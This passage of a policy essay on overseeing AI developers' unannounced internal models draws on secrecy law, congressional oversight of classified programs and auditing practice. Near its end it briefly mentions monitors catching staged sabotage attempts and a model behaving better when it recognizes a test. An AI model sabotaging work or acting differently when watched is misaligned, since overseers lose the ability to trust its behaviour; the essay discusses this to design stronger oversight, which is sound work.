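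Critics have also asked for a higher standard of proof. In the Khashoggi case, the Committee to Protect Journalists wanted the agencies to show that an answer *would* cause harm. The judges replied that the executive order on classification requires only that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause harm, and that any prediction about national security is partly speculative. The judges have a point, because a judge who sees one fact at a time can't easily tell which one a foreign spy could combine with others to uncover a secret.

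But defenders of deference have no good answer to the government's record in its own leading cases. About a year after Scowcroft warned against naming the CIA, a new administration took a different view. In the drone case, the CIA filed a brief in Washington defending its right not to say whether it had records on targeted killings, and shortly afterward told a New York court that it did. These episodes suggest that a judge who asks only whether a harm is plausible will have trouble telling a serious danger from one that officials will soon stop worrying about, though they don't prove that the officials were insincere.

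### What a law for AI companies would have to add

The developer of Model X doesn't need a Glomar response because, like the railroad in 1911, it has no duty to answer anyone. To apply the courts' test to companies, a legislature would have to create such a duty and an exception to it, and have a judge decide when the exception applies.

The duty could require each large developer to state on fixed dates whether its staff are using an unannounced frontier model. This would work better than responding to individual requests, because people seldom ask about something they have never heard of.

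The exception would have to name the harms that justify silence. Scowcroft's diplomatic argument hardly applies, since a foreign government doesn't have to retaliate just because an American company has trained a model. The reasoning in *Gardels* fits better, because a thief could learn where to look if the company confirmed that Model X exists. But a company deserves less deference than the CIA. Judges defer to intelligence officials because those officials are responsible for national security and see evidence that a court doesn't. A developer profits from its silence and may know less than the government about who is trying to rob it. It should therefore have to prove that harm is likely, perhaps with a supporting statement from an agency that has no plans to use the model.

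Making the refusals uninformative is harder. If six developers must answer and only one invokes the exception, everyone will guess that it has a dangerous model. The CIA solved this problem by refusing everybody, so its refusals didn't reveal which of about 100 universities were involved. If all six developers refused every time, though, the duty to answer would be worthless.

A split answer would avoid most of this problem. Every developer would have to disclose that a new model exists and when staff started using it, but decline to discuss its hacking skills until an agreed later stage, even if the model is bad at hacking. The company could then announce Model X on February 1, and its later silence about the day-15 results would reveal nothing. This weakens the best argument for hiding a model's existence, which is that people would immediately ask what it can do. The rule would work only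 if companies also stopped publicizing mediocre hacking scores, because otherwise silence would again suggest a strong one.

A court or an independent regulator could judge the company's case for secrecy, and *Phillippi* offers a sensible procedure. The company would publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could, and the court or regulator would read the rest in private. An auditor with access to the company could argue the other side, which would partly address the judges' concern in 1976 that a private review hears only one side.

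### Model X before and after a leak

Suppose Congress copied the courts' test, with an exception for cases where admitting a model's existence could reasonably be expected to help someone steal or misuse it. A developer refuses to say whether it has an unannounced model, and a journalist challenges the refusal. The table covers each event separately.

| What happens | Could the developer still refuse to confirm Model X? | Why |
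|---|---|---|
| Day 50: nothing has leaked | Probably | The hacking results make its fear of theft plausible |
| Day 60: a newspaper publishes a leaked draft announcement | Yes | A leak is not an official statement |
| Day 62: a former engineer confirms the story | Yes | Former employees can't speak for the company |
| Day 65: a state official mentions Model X at a hearing | Yes | The state is not the company's superior |
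| Day 72: the chief executive says the company always has better models in-house | Probably | The remark is too general to identify a particular model |
| Day 75: the chief executive says an unannounced model is writing much of the next one | Probably not | It would be absurd to go on refusing, as in the drone case |
| Day 80: the parent company says staff have used Model X since February 1 | No | A parent can speak for its subsidiary, and the statement is specific |

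Even on day 80, the developer would have to confirm only what its parent had said. It could still withhold the test results and the model's role in training its successor if another exception covered them.

The result on day 50 would depend heavily on the standard of proof. If a plausible fear of harm is enough, almost any developer with a good hacking model would win. If the developer has to show that harm is likely, one that thieves already watch would probably lose, while a little-known one might win. On day 10, before the hacking tests, either developer would have a much weaker case.

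The courts' rule that official confirmation ends the right to refuse, but a leak doesn't, suits companies least. Official silence after a leak can be useful in diplomacy because it lets a foreign government pretend not to know. But a thief will act on a convincing draft announcement whether or not the company confirms it. Under the courts' rule, Anthropic would have kept its right to refuse when a draft about Mythos leaked, and lost it only when it confirmed that the model existed. A company that cared more about secrecy could have stayed silent. The public would then have had only a rumor, though thieves would still have had a good lead.

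A law that ended the right to secrecy as soon as anything leaked would reward the leaker. Under such a law, the burglars at Hughes's office would in effect have declassified the project. It would be better to follow *Florez* and let the judge treat an authentic leak as evidence. The company would then have to explain what further harm its confirmation could do, and for Model X it might struggle to name any.

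Ordinary lawsuits would be far too slow to settle these disputes. The ACLU waited more than three years for a ruling that the CIA had to admit having records about drones. Connell filed his request in May 2017 and lost his appeal in August 2024. At either pace, a dispute over Model X would end long after day 100, and probably after the company had replaced the model. A company that may stay silent until someone rules against it could win by dragging out the case, so the law would have to require a decision within days and specify what happens if the judge misses the deadline.

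## What Congress's oversight of classified programs shows

If only officials or auditors know about Model X, the people who check its developer can't tell the public what they find. Congress has long had this problem with secret government programs, because the few members who learn about one are usually forbidden to discuss it, even with colleagues. People disagree about whether such overseers can restrain a program. The record suggests that they sometimes can if they learn of it early, have expert help and can withhold something the program needs, though a briefing alone achieves very little.

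### The Manhattan Project

The Army took over the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942 and had spent roughly $2 billion on it by the end of the war. Congress had no intelligence committees then, and no law required anyone to tell it about secret programs. Officials hid the money in vague budget lines such as "Expediting Production". In June 1943 a Senate committee investigating waste in war production became curious about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson phoned the chairman, Harry Truman, and asked him not to investigate it. Truman agreed, and got a full explanation only in April 1945, after he became president.

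By early 1944 the atomic bomb project's funding had become too large to hide. Stimson and others told three House leaders about the bomb in February and four senators in June, and all seven agreed to get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. These seven, out of 531 members, are an exception to Kokotajlo's claim in the AI Futures Project essay that the project stayed secret from Congress. Even they probably knew less than Stalin, whose spies included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the bomb's design.

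The seven could have refused the money, but they had no staff who could assess the project and little reason to oppose a weapon that might win the war. Other members learned more by questioning the spending. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, pressed the War Department for an explanation, and in May 1945 the Army let him and four colleagues tour the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

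### What officials must now tell Congress

Most of the current rules for intelligence agencies date from 1991, when Congress rewrote them after the Iran-Contra affair. In January 1986 President Reagan had approved secret arms sales to Iran and instructed the CIA not to tell Congress. Members found out ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine broke the story.

Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities, including important ones that haven't started yet. The president must also promptly report any illegal activity. But an agency doesn't need the committees' approval and can go ahead over their objections.

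Agencies must also hand over documents the committees request for their work, including the legal basis for an activity. But the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* limits these duties to what is consistent with "due regard" for protecting intelligence sources and other exceptionally sensitive matters. A president can cite that phrase to argue for telling fewer people.

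Stricter rules apply to covert actions, operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must first sign a finding, a written decision that the operation supports foreign policy and is important to national security. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* normally requires that both committees receive the finding before the operation begins. A finding can't authorize actions that have already happened or that break the law.

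In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight members of Congress about a covert action: the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this arrangement, known as the Gang of Eight, to a 1980 law. The president can also begin an operation without telling anyone in Congress, but must then explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law doesn't define.

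Congress tightened these rules in October 2010. A president who tells only the Gang of Eight must now give them the reasons in writing. Within 180 days, the president must either let every committee member see the finding or justify the restriction again. Meanwhile, the president must give the other members a general description of the finding, so they know it exists. The president must also record who received the finding and when, which makes it harder to argue later about what members knew.

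The Defense Department has separate rules for special access programs, which are classified programs with tighter limits on who may know of them than their classification level alone requires. Under the U.S. Code, such a program can't start until 30 days after the congressional committees responsible for defense policy and spending receive notice of it. The law also describes annual reports that give each program's milestones, past costs and expected costs over several years. For a new program, the department has to justify the special secrecy and identify existing programs with similar technology or missions, which could help members of Congress notice duplicate spending.

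The secretary of defense can leave information out of these reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. For these "waived" programs, the omitted information goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee and subcommittee, at most 12 people. The 30-day wait still applies.

A 2016 law ended the duty to submit the annual reports after December 31, 2021, according to a note elsewhere in the U.S. Code, although the Code still contains the text that describes them. The 30-day wait remains in effect. Another provision of the Code imposes a similar wait on secret programs in parts of the government that other reporting rules don't cover, and it bars an agency from spending any money on such a program until it has briefed congressional leaders.

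### The NSA's surveillance program

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without the court orders that a 1978 law normally required. On October 25, a few weeks after the program began, officials briefed the four leaders of the intelligence committees. By the time the press revealed part of the program in December 2005, officials had held 17 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA for most of that time, later said that nobody at the briefings had ever suggested stopping the program.

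Jay Rockefeller had been the senior Democrat on the Senate committee since January 2003, but his staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard about the program on July 17, 2003. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. According to Shrader's Associated Press article *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*, Rockefeller explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult anyone who was, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He locked away a copy of the letter as proof of his concerns. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to a passage from his book quoted by the civil liberties group EFF.

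Other leaders complained that the briefings had been incomplete. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was alarmed by reports that the program went far beyond what officials had described to her. Tom Daschle, who led the Senate Democrats, later said there had been "omissions of consequence", according to Media Matters (2006), a group that criticizes conservative media. Daschle couldn't take notes, bring staff or speak to anyone about a briefing at the White House.

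Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, criticized Rockefeller, telling The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has significant tools and "feigning helplessness" isn't one of them. He thought Rockefeller could have asked the committee to act or proposed legislation. But most of the committee didn't know the program existed, and a bill to ban it would have revealed it. Still, Roberts was right that Rockefeller had some options. He could have kept pressing the White House to brief the committee's lawyers, or held up a nomination without saying why.

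The administration may also have briefed fewer people than the law required. The Gang of Eight rule applies to covert actions, which by law exclude activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence, and the NSA was collecting intelligence. The administration's better argument was that "due regard" for secrecy justified telling so few people, but that phrase is so vague that members could hardly have known whether officials were following the law.

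The most effective resistance came from inside the executive branch. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, had written the early opinions supporting the program without his supervisor's knowledge. When Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin reviewed Yoo's work in 2003, they found serious legal flaws and later concluded that Yoo had misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. In March 2004 James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to approve parts of the program.

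On March 10 the White House summoned the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting about the dispute. It didn't invite anyone from the Justice Department, so the leaders had to judge a legal disagreement without hearing from the lawyers who objected. White House counsel Alberto Gonzales said afterward that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Rockefeller, Daschle and the House Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, denied that there was such a consensus.

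President Bush renewed the program the next day without the department's approval. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and FBI director Robert Mueller told Bush that he was considering resigning too. On March 17 Bush changed parts of the program and ended activities that the department thought had no legal basis. The officials who forced this change had read and understood the legal opinions and could threaten a damaging series of resignations, none of which was true of the Gang of Eight when it met on March 10.

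Even after the press revealed the program, Congress was slow to investigate. In February 2006 Rockefeller wanted the Senate committee to authorize an inquiry, but Roberts blocked a vote with a procedural maneuver, according to *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Failure to Vote* (2006). In *Senator Roberts Issues Statement on Terrorist Surveillance* (2006), Roberts called an investigation unwarranted and potentially harmful to the program. Better briefings would not have changed his position, because he knew about the program and supported it.

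In May the White House finally agreed to brief both full committees. Rockefeller (2006) called this the first sign that the White House was serious about oversight. President Bush had just nominated Hayden to lead the CIA, and the Senate hearing was about to begin, so the Senate's power to reject him probably helped secure the briefings.

### The CIA's detention program

The CIA started holding suspected terrorists in secret prisons in 2002, and in August it began using waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods. It did not tell the leaders of the intelligence committees about these methods until September. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, asked for more information. The CIA didn't provide it, and its staff noted in internal emails that Graham would soon leave the committee.

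Most committee members were first briefed on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the program's 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

Harman, one of the few members who knew earlier, objected in writing. After a briefing in February 2003, she asked the CIA's top lawyer whether the president had approved the methods, and urged the agency to keep its videotapes of interrogations. She had a lawful way to complain but no way to make the CIA act on her complaint, and the agency destroyed the tapes in November 2005.

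The destruction of the tapes eventually led to a much more thorough investigation. After the press reported the destruction in December 2007, the Senate committee began examining CIA records, and in March 2009 it voted for a full inquiry. Its staff had access to more than six million pages of documents. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which concluded that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress, the White House and the Justice Department about the program.

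The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans rejected many of the conclusions, especially the finding that the methods had not produced valuable intelligence. But the two sides could argue about specific cables and dates, which Rockefeller could not have done after a single briefing on the NSA program.

The investigation came too late to stop the interrogations, because President Obama had ended the program in January 2009. But it helped lead Congress in 2015 to restrict interrogators throughout the government to methods in the Army's field manual.

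The inquiry also showed how much investigators depend on the agency they investigate. The staff had to work on computers the CIA supplied, and CIA employees searched files there that were supposed to be off limits to them. CIA director John Brennan apologized in 2014.

### The A-12 aircraft

The A-12 was a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it for at most about $4.8 billion. Congress had begun requiring annual reports on special access programs a month earlier, so the defense committees should have received the A-12's costs every year.

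The figures did not show Congress that the program was in trouble. In April 1990, Defense Secretary Cheney told Congress that it was in good shape. About five weeks later, the contractors admitted that they would miss their deadlines and couldn't finish the work for the agreed price. A Navy inquiry found that government cost analysts had already seen signs of a large overrun, but their warnings hadn't reached Cheney. Secrecy made the problem worse by limiting how many analysts could examine the program.

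Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991. The government had paid about $2.7 billion, and the plane had never flown. In the lawsuit over who should bear the loss, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that courts couldn't decide one of the main disputes without exposing state secrets.

In this case, members knew about the program and could have cut its funding, but nothing they received gave them a good reason to. The officials who briefed them didn't know the true cost either. An AI company could have a similar problem if its executives assure a regulator that Model X is under control without having read an engineer's report that it isn't.

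### Programs that closed oversight did change

Defenders of closed oversight can reply that the public mostly hears about its failures. If a few members quietly talk a president out of a bad idea, the episode may stay secret for decades. These four cases therefore can't show how often closed oversight fails.

Some successes have become public. In 1983 the intelligence committees reportedly objected to a CIA plan to overthrow the military ruler of Suriname, and the Reagan administration dropped it. In 2004 President Bush reportedly scaled back a secret plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's coming election after Pelosi protested. These accounts come from press reports and former officials, so they are less certain than the records of the failures. In both cases members objected before the operation was under way, when the plan was still fairly easy to give up.

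Rockefeller had more success with another secret program. In December 2004, while he still couldn't discuss the NSA's surveillance, he told the Senate that this program was wasteful and dangerous to national security, without saying what it was. Newspapers soon reported that it was a stealth spy satellite whose estimated cost had risen from about $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The Senate intelligence committee had reportedly voted two years in a row to end it, but the appropriations committees had kept funding it. The director of national intelligence canceled it in 2007.

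The same senator could do much more about the satellite than about the surveillance program. The whole committee knew about the satellite, committee staff could study the plans, and the satellite needed new funding every year. Canceling it still took several years because other committees disagreed.

Control of money can also fail if a program finds another source of funds. In 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from supporting the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Reagan's staff turned to foreign governments and private donors, and diverted profits from arms sales to Iran. The U.S. Code now requires agencies to report intelligence activities they fund with money Congress didn't appropriate. Congress has even less control over AI companies' funding, because nearly all of it comes from customers and investors.

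### What an overseer of AI companies would need

These cases suggest that an overseer of AI companies would need early notice, expert staff, access to documents, some substitute for control over funding, and a lawful way to object. Congress could create a small regulator with these powers, or give them to one of its own committees.

Early notice is the easiest part to copy. If the developer of Model X gave notice when training ended on January 18 and then had to wait 30 days, its staff couldn't start using the model until February 17 (day 17). The law would need an exception for safety tests, since the overseer would want to see the results before the wait ended. The Gang of Eight's timetable would be much too slow. If the developer told only a few overseers on February 1, the 180-day review wouldn't come until July 31, long after day 100.

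Those overseers would also need help to understand what they heard. Rockefeller's letter is a good argument against briefing any official alone. A regulator should be able to bring a machine-learning expert and a lawyer of its choosing to every briefing on Model X. It should also be able to speak privately with the company's safety staff, including those who disagree with the executives. In March 2004 the White House could keep the dissenting lawyers away from the Gang of Eight, and a company would be tempted to keep dissenting staff away from a regulator.

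Documents might be easier to get from a company than from a president. According to Fox News' *Sen. Roberts*, Roberts argued that no statute could take away the president's constitutional power to conduct the NSA's surveillance. An AI company has no comparable power. A congressional committee could already subpoena records about Model X, and trade secrecy wouldn't normally excuse the company from complying. But the committee would first have to suspect that there was something to ask for. A standing duty to hand over test results, monitoring logs and records of computing use would solve that problem and let the regulator check the figures itself.

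Nothing fully replaces Congress's control of funding when the program belongs to a private company. Federal agencies could refuse to buy from a company that didn't cooperate, but this would have little effect on a company that earns most of its revenue elsewhere, and none on one that sells nothing. The most direct substitute is a power to order the company to stop using a model, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. But Model X would keep running until an official intervened and could defend the decision in court, whereas a secret government program stops unless Congress keeps funding it.

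Congress could reverse that by making the company get permission for internal use every few months. This would amount to licensing, and officials could exploit it to extract favors. More modestly, Congress could let the regulator extend the initial 30-day wait once, perhaps by another 30 days, if it gives written reasons. For Model X, that would postpone internal use to March 19 (day 47). The regulator would have leverage before staff came to depend on the model, and the company would know when the delay had to end. But this power would have expired by day 70, when Model X starts helping to build its successor, so the regulator would still need an emergency power for later dangers.

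Finally, overseers need a way to object that other people will hear. The Constitution shields members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor, although their own chamber can punish them for revealing secrets. The Senate intelligence committee can also ask the full Senate to vote on publishing classified information over the president's objection. An employee of an AI regulator would have neither of these protections unless Congress provided something similar.

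Congress could let the regulator take an unresolved objection to a full congressional committee, with its staff present, within a few days. If that failed, the regulator could publicly announce its objection to something the company was doing internally, without describing it, much as Rockefeller did with the satellite. People would probably guess that an undisclosed model was involved, so a developer that wanted to keep Model X secret would have a strong reason to settle the dispute before the announcement.

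## How auditors of secret work operate in other fields

Members of Congress oversee secret programs alongside many other duties, but some people audit secret work as their main job. Government accountants check classified contracts, and bank examiners read files that depositors can't see. Critics doubt that such auditors can stay independent of the organizations that give them access, or that outsiders should trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence. The record in four other fields suggests that loss of independence is only part of the problem. Auditors with secure jobs and strong legal powers have still missed important things because nobody told them where to look, or found serious faults and failed to get them fixed.

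### Classified defense contracts

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks whether companies charge the Defense Department correctly. For decades, a unit called the Field Detachment did most of its secret work. The DoD Inspector General (2017) traces the unit to 1958, when the Air Force's auditors started it to support airborne reconnaissance programs. The unit joined DCAA in 1968 and had about 450 staff by late 2015.

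Auditors from the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) work for the Pentagon's chief financial officer, not for the company or the office buying the weapon. At major contractors they have permanent offices inside the plant, in space the company must provide. DCAA (2024) says being on site helps them understand how the company works. They can ask for management reports and board minutes as well as invoices, if these affect what the government pays.

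DCAA tells its offices not to sign nondisclosure agreements with contractors, because an agreement might appear to limit the auditors' access. It also considers them unnecessary, because an auditor who leaks a company's trade secrets already faces up to a year in prison and the loss of the job under federal law. METR's staff at Anthropic, by contrast, have a duty of confidentiality to the company they examine, under terms the company negotiated.

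If a contractor refuses to hand over records, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lets DCAA's director subpoena them, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The auditors can also challenge the costs in question or suspend payments.

Auditors at the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) have limited control over what happens to their findings. Their role is mostly advisory, and the official who manages the contract, called the contracting officer, decides whether to release a report. Under DCAA's *CAM Chapter 10* (2025), the company usually sees a draft and can add a written reply, but auditors do not show it reports about suspected misconduct. The public does not normally see the reports. The main outside check is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which can read DCAA's files on any completed audit.

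The Field Detachment's greatest weakness was that it didn't always know which contracts there were to audit. According to the inspector general, it typically learned of a secret contract when a government customer asked for a service, such as approving a bill. Some customers bypassed the unit by sending bills straight to the contracting officer. One branch office knew of a large special access contract that was missing from the agency's annual audit plan. The unit's regional director couldn't guarantee that it had identified every classified contract.

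DCAA's director disputed the finding, replying that contracting officers have to tell the agency about new contracts and that auditors also discover secret work through bills, meetings and the annual report to Congress. The inspector general answered that the notice doesn't have to say whether a contract is classified. The director also conceded that knowing about every classified contract was outside DCAA's control. So after almost 60 years, a unit with security clearances, backed by subpoena power, still depended on other people to tell it that a program existed. An auditor of AI models would have the same problem if its list left out Model X.

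Secrecy also made the audits harder to do well. Only one auditor in a branch had access to one program, so the direct supervisor couldn't review the work. DCAA's director said that another cleared person supervises in such cases, but the inspector general was not convinced. In August 2014 the unit lost permission to use its classified computer system, and it still had no replacement in May 2017. Staff withdrew requests for classified assignments because they would have had to do the work on paper. The agency also prioritized a backlog of ordinary audits, and some cleared auditors hadn't worked on a classified one in over three years.

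The auditors were themselves a security risk. Some of their offices kept papers from different secret programs in the same safe drawers without the required agreements, and some staff had not completed their security training.

The Department of Defense has since changed the arrangement. Its *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) directs the central office for these programs to get auditors the information they need while limiting detailed briefings. In July 2025 DCAA moved the Field Detachment's offices into three new directorates, where they continue to audit classified work, according to the agency's *Introducing the Land, Sea and Air Directorates* (2025). Fix (2025), a former DCAA manager, reports in *DCAA Says Good-Bye to Its Field Detachment* that headquarters kept a small number of projects.

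### The intelligence agencies

GAO is more independent than DCAA. Congress funds it, and the president can't dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO publishes most of its reports, but it has trouble getting access when it audits intelligence agencies.

Gene Dodaro, then acting head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), complained that the intelligence agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded GAO's work for the intelligence committees", as quoted by McClanahan, a national security lawyer. Congress responded in 2010 by requiring the director of national intelligence, the official responsible for those agencies, to decide how much GAO could see and issue the access rules after consulting it (U.S. Code, *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*, 2021).

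Intelligence Community Directive 114, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (ODNI, 2011), took effect in June 2011. It tells US intelligence agencies to cooperate as fully as possible with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and to consider each request separately. Aftergood (2011), in *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*, thought it might expand GAO's role. GAO staff with clearances can generally get finished intelligence reports that are relevant to a review GAO has announced. For audits of core intelligence work, including collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding, agencies generally withhold anything that the congressional intelligence committees oversee. They never provide information about sources and methods or covert action.

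The directive has some useful protections. An agency can't issue a blanket refusal to GAO, and has to look for another way to meet a request it won't grant in full. If it still refuses, it must explain why in writing. But GAO has little power to challenge the explanation. It can normally sue a federal agency for records, but not if they concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

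GAO has still produced useful public work under these rules. It examined how eight civilian intelligence agencies counted their contractors, and found the figures too unreliable to show how much the agencies depended on contractors. The public learned about this management problem without learning what the contractors did. A Senate committee held a hearing on the subject in June 2014, which FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) treats as a sign that GAO's role in intelligence oversight had revived.

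A similar rule at an AI company would let auditors study staffing and training courses but allow the company to withhold records of what Model X was doing, so even honest, well-written audits could miss the main danger.

### Bank examiners

Bank examiners have the strongest powers of the four. They work for public bodies such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and some work on site at the largest banks all year. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a risky practice, fine it or remove its executives.

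Nearly all bank examiners' findings are confidential. An examination report remains the regulator's property even when the bank holds a copy, and the bank generally can't publish it or reveal its rating. Regulators fear that news of a bad rating would make depositors withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have recovered. They also expect bankers to speak more openly in private. But regulators normally have to publish formal orders, though they can delay if publication would seriously threaten the bank.

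Even examiners inside a bank can miss something large. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a portfolio of complex credit bets in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had not told the OCC how big and risky the portfolio was, and had left data about it out of regular reports. The examiners had the legal right to see everything, but they didn't know what to ask for, and the OCC started to pay close attention only after journalists wrote about the trades in April.

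Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank knew about many of its problems. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2021 examiners had already found serious weaknesses in its plans for a sudden loss of funding. On March 9 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known faults quickly enough.

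The public saw those findings only after the bank had collapsed. Earlier publication would have put pressure on the bank's managers, but it might also have started the run sooner. Investors might not have paid attention anyway, since the bank's large losses on bonds were in its published accounts and most people overlooked them for months.

The concern about bank runs doesn't carry over well to AI. A report that Model X's monitoring has gaps would embarrass the developer and might help an attacker, but it wouldn't make the model more dangerous the way a bad rating can make a bank insolvent. AI auditors therefore have less reason than bank examiners to keep their general criticisms secret.

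Public employment doesn't guarantee independence. In 2009 the economist David Beim reviewed the New York Fed's bank supervision at the Fed's request and found its staff too deferential to the banks. Relying on fees can also weaken a regulator's independence, even when the fees are compulsory. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, paid 12% to 15% of the budget of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Lenders could switch regulators by changing the type of charter they held, so a strict agency risked losing income. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

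### Twelve months to fix a fault

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Most of its funding comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so the audit firms don't pay for their own inspections.

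Audit firms with more than 100 listed clients are inspected every year, and the others at least once every three years. A firm that refuses to cooperate can lose the registration it needs to audit listed companies.

The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the companies audited. It keeps criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls, such as poor training or weak supervision, private unless the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report.

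This gives firms a good reason to improve, and it doesn't punish a firm for a problem it has already solved. But it can be slow. The board sent Deloitte a report in May 2008 but didn't publish its criticisms of the firm's quality controls until October 2011. Deloitte had 12 months to make changes, and the board then took time to decide whether they were good enough. A firm can also ask the SEC to review that decision before publication. When the board is satisfied with a firm's changes, outsiders can't check its judgment.

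Former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and a contact still working there, gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the board's inspectors planned to examine. The firm reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leaks and over cheating on internal training exams. An AI company that knew which monitoring logs an auditor would read next could prepare in the same way.

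The other episode was more encouraging, because the threat of an automatic penalty achieved what years of negotiation had not. For over a decade, China had prevented the board from fully inspecting audit firms there. In 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the board couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2022 the board announced that it had gained complete access in China for the first time.

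| Auditor | Employer | Access | Power to compel | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCAA, on classified contracts | Defense Department | Contractors' records, if it knows the contract exists | Subpoenas; can suspend payments | None; the contracting officer decides |
| GAO, on intelligence agencies | Congress | Case by case, with most core intelligence work excluded | Very little | Unclassified findings |
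| Bank examiners | Public regulators | All of a bank's affairs | Orders, fines and removal of executives | Formal orders; other findings stay confidential |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | A nonprofit board that the SEC oversees | Audit firms' files and staff | Can end a firm's right to audit listed companies | Faults in particular audits; criticisms of quality controls if the firm doesn't fix them in 12 months |

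### When the published accounts may be altered

These auditors sometimes stay silent, but their statements are supposed to be true. A federal accounting rule goes further by letting agencies change their published accounts to hide classified activities. Under the rule, Statement 56, which the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board issued in October 2018, an agency can leave information out or move a whole unit's accounts into another organization's. Some changes can alter the totals. The board can also issue interpretations that allow further changes, and can classify those interpretations.

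Agencies don't say whether they have used the rule. In their accounts, they state only, in standard wording, that accounting rules allow changes to protect classified information. Agencies with nothing to hide use the same wording, so readers can't infer anything from it, as with the CIA's uniform refusals about universities.

Readers of an agency's accounts can no longer tell whether an unremarkable figure is real. The Pentagon's own inspector general objected to the draft because the change was so broad that it amounted to a different basis of accounting. Supporters of the change can point out that cleared auditors still see the true figures, and that an enemy could learn a lot from a sudden jump in one agency's spending.

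For AI companies, Statement 56 is a good example of what to avoid. Suppose an auditor is allowed to change a public report to conceal Model X, and writes that the company's most capable internal model is one it announced last fall. Once people learn that auditors are allowed to do this, they have no reason to believe any auditor's report, including the accurate ones. Auditors should be allowed to omit information, but never to publish a false statement. METR's practice of listing what Anthropic removed is much better, although a visible gap can hint at a secret. Auditors could reduce that problem by using the same list of permitted omissions for every company.

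### What would work at an AI company

A public body should appoint AI auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, but the history of the Office of Thrift Supervision shows that this isn't enough. No single developer should provide much of the money, and developers shouldn't be able to choose a more lenient regulator.

Auditors should get access automatically. The developer of Model X would have to give them the model on February 1, when staff get it, and would lose the right to use it internally if it refused. The auditors would also need records that the company doesn't select for them, since both the Field Detachment and the examiners at JPMorgan depended too much on what others chose to report.

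The auditors should report serious faults to a regulator that can order the company to act, and the case of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that the regulator needs deadlines too. Publication would then put pressure on both the company and the regulator. A limit of 12 months is far too long for AI, because a fault found on day 15 would stay private until February 2028, long after Model X had helped build its successor. With a limit of 30 days, the auditors would publish an unfixed fault on day 45. They could leave out Model X's name, much as the accounting board leaves out the names of audit clients, and say only that the company doesn't monitor all internal use of its models.

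The standards that auditors apply are the hardest thing to copy. DCAA's auditors compare a company's costs with written rules, and bank examiners can check whether a bank holds enough capital. AI auditors have no settled rules like these, so their verdict on Model X would largely be a personal judgment.

Auditors of secret AI models could use two kinds of report that DCAA issues. In the first, auditors run tests the customer has specified and describe the results, without giving the assurance of a full examination. DCAA doesn't let them call this an audit. Auditors at an AI company might report that monitors caught 170 of 200 staged sabotage attempts, and let readers decide whether that is good enough. In the second, auditors who couldn't get enough evidence formally decline to give an opinion and explain what limited their work. Model X's auditors could do the same, instead of guessing,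 if the developer withheld the logs of the model's work.

The figures in a company's accounts stay the same whoever reads them, but a model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test. Auditors of Model X would therefore need records of its everyday work, and the company shouldn't know in advance which days they will choose.

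## How an unreported model could be detected

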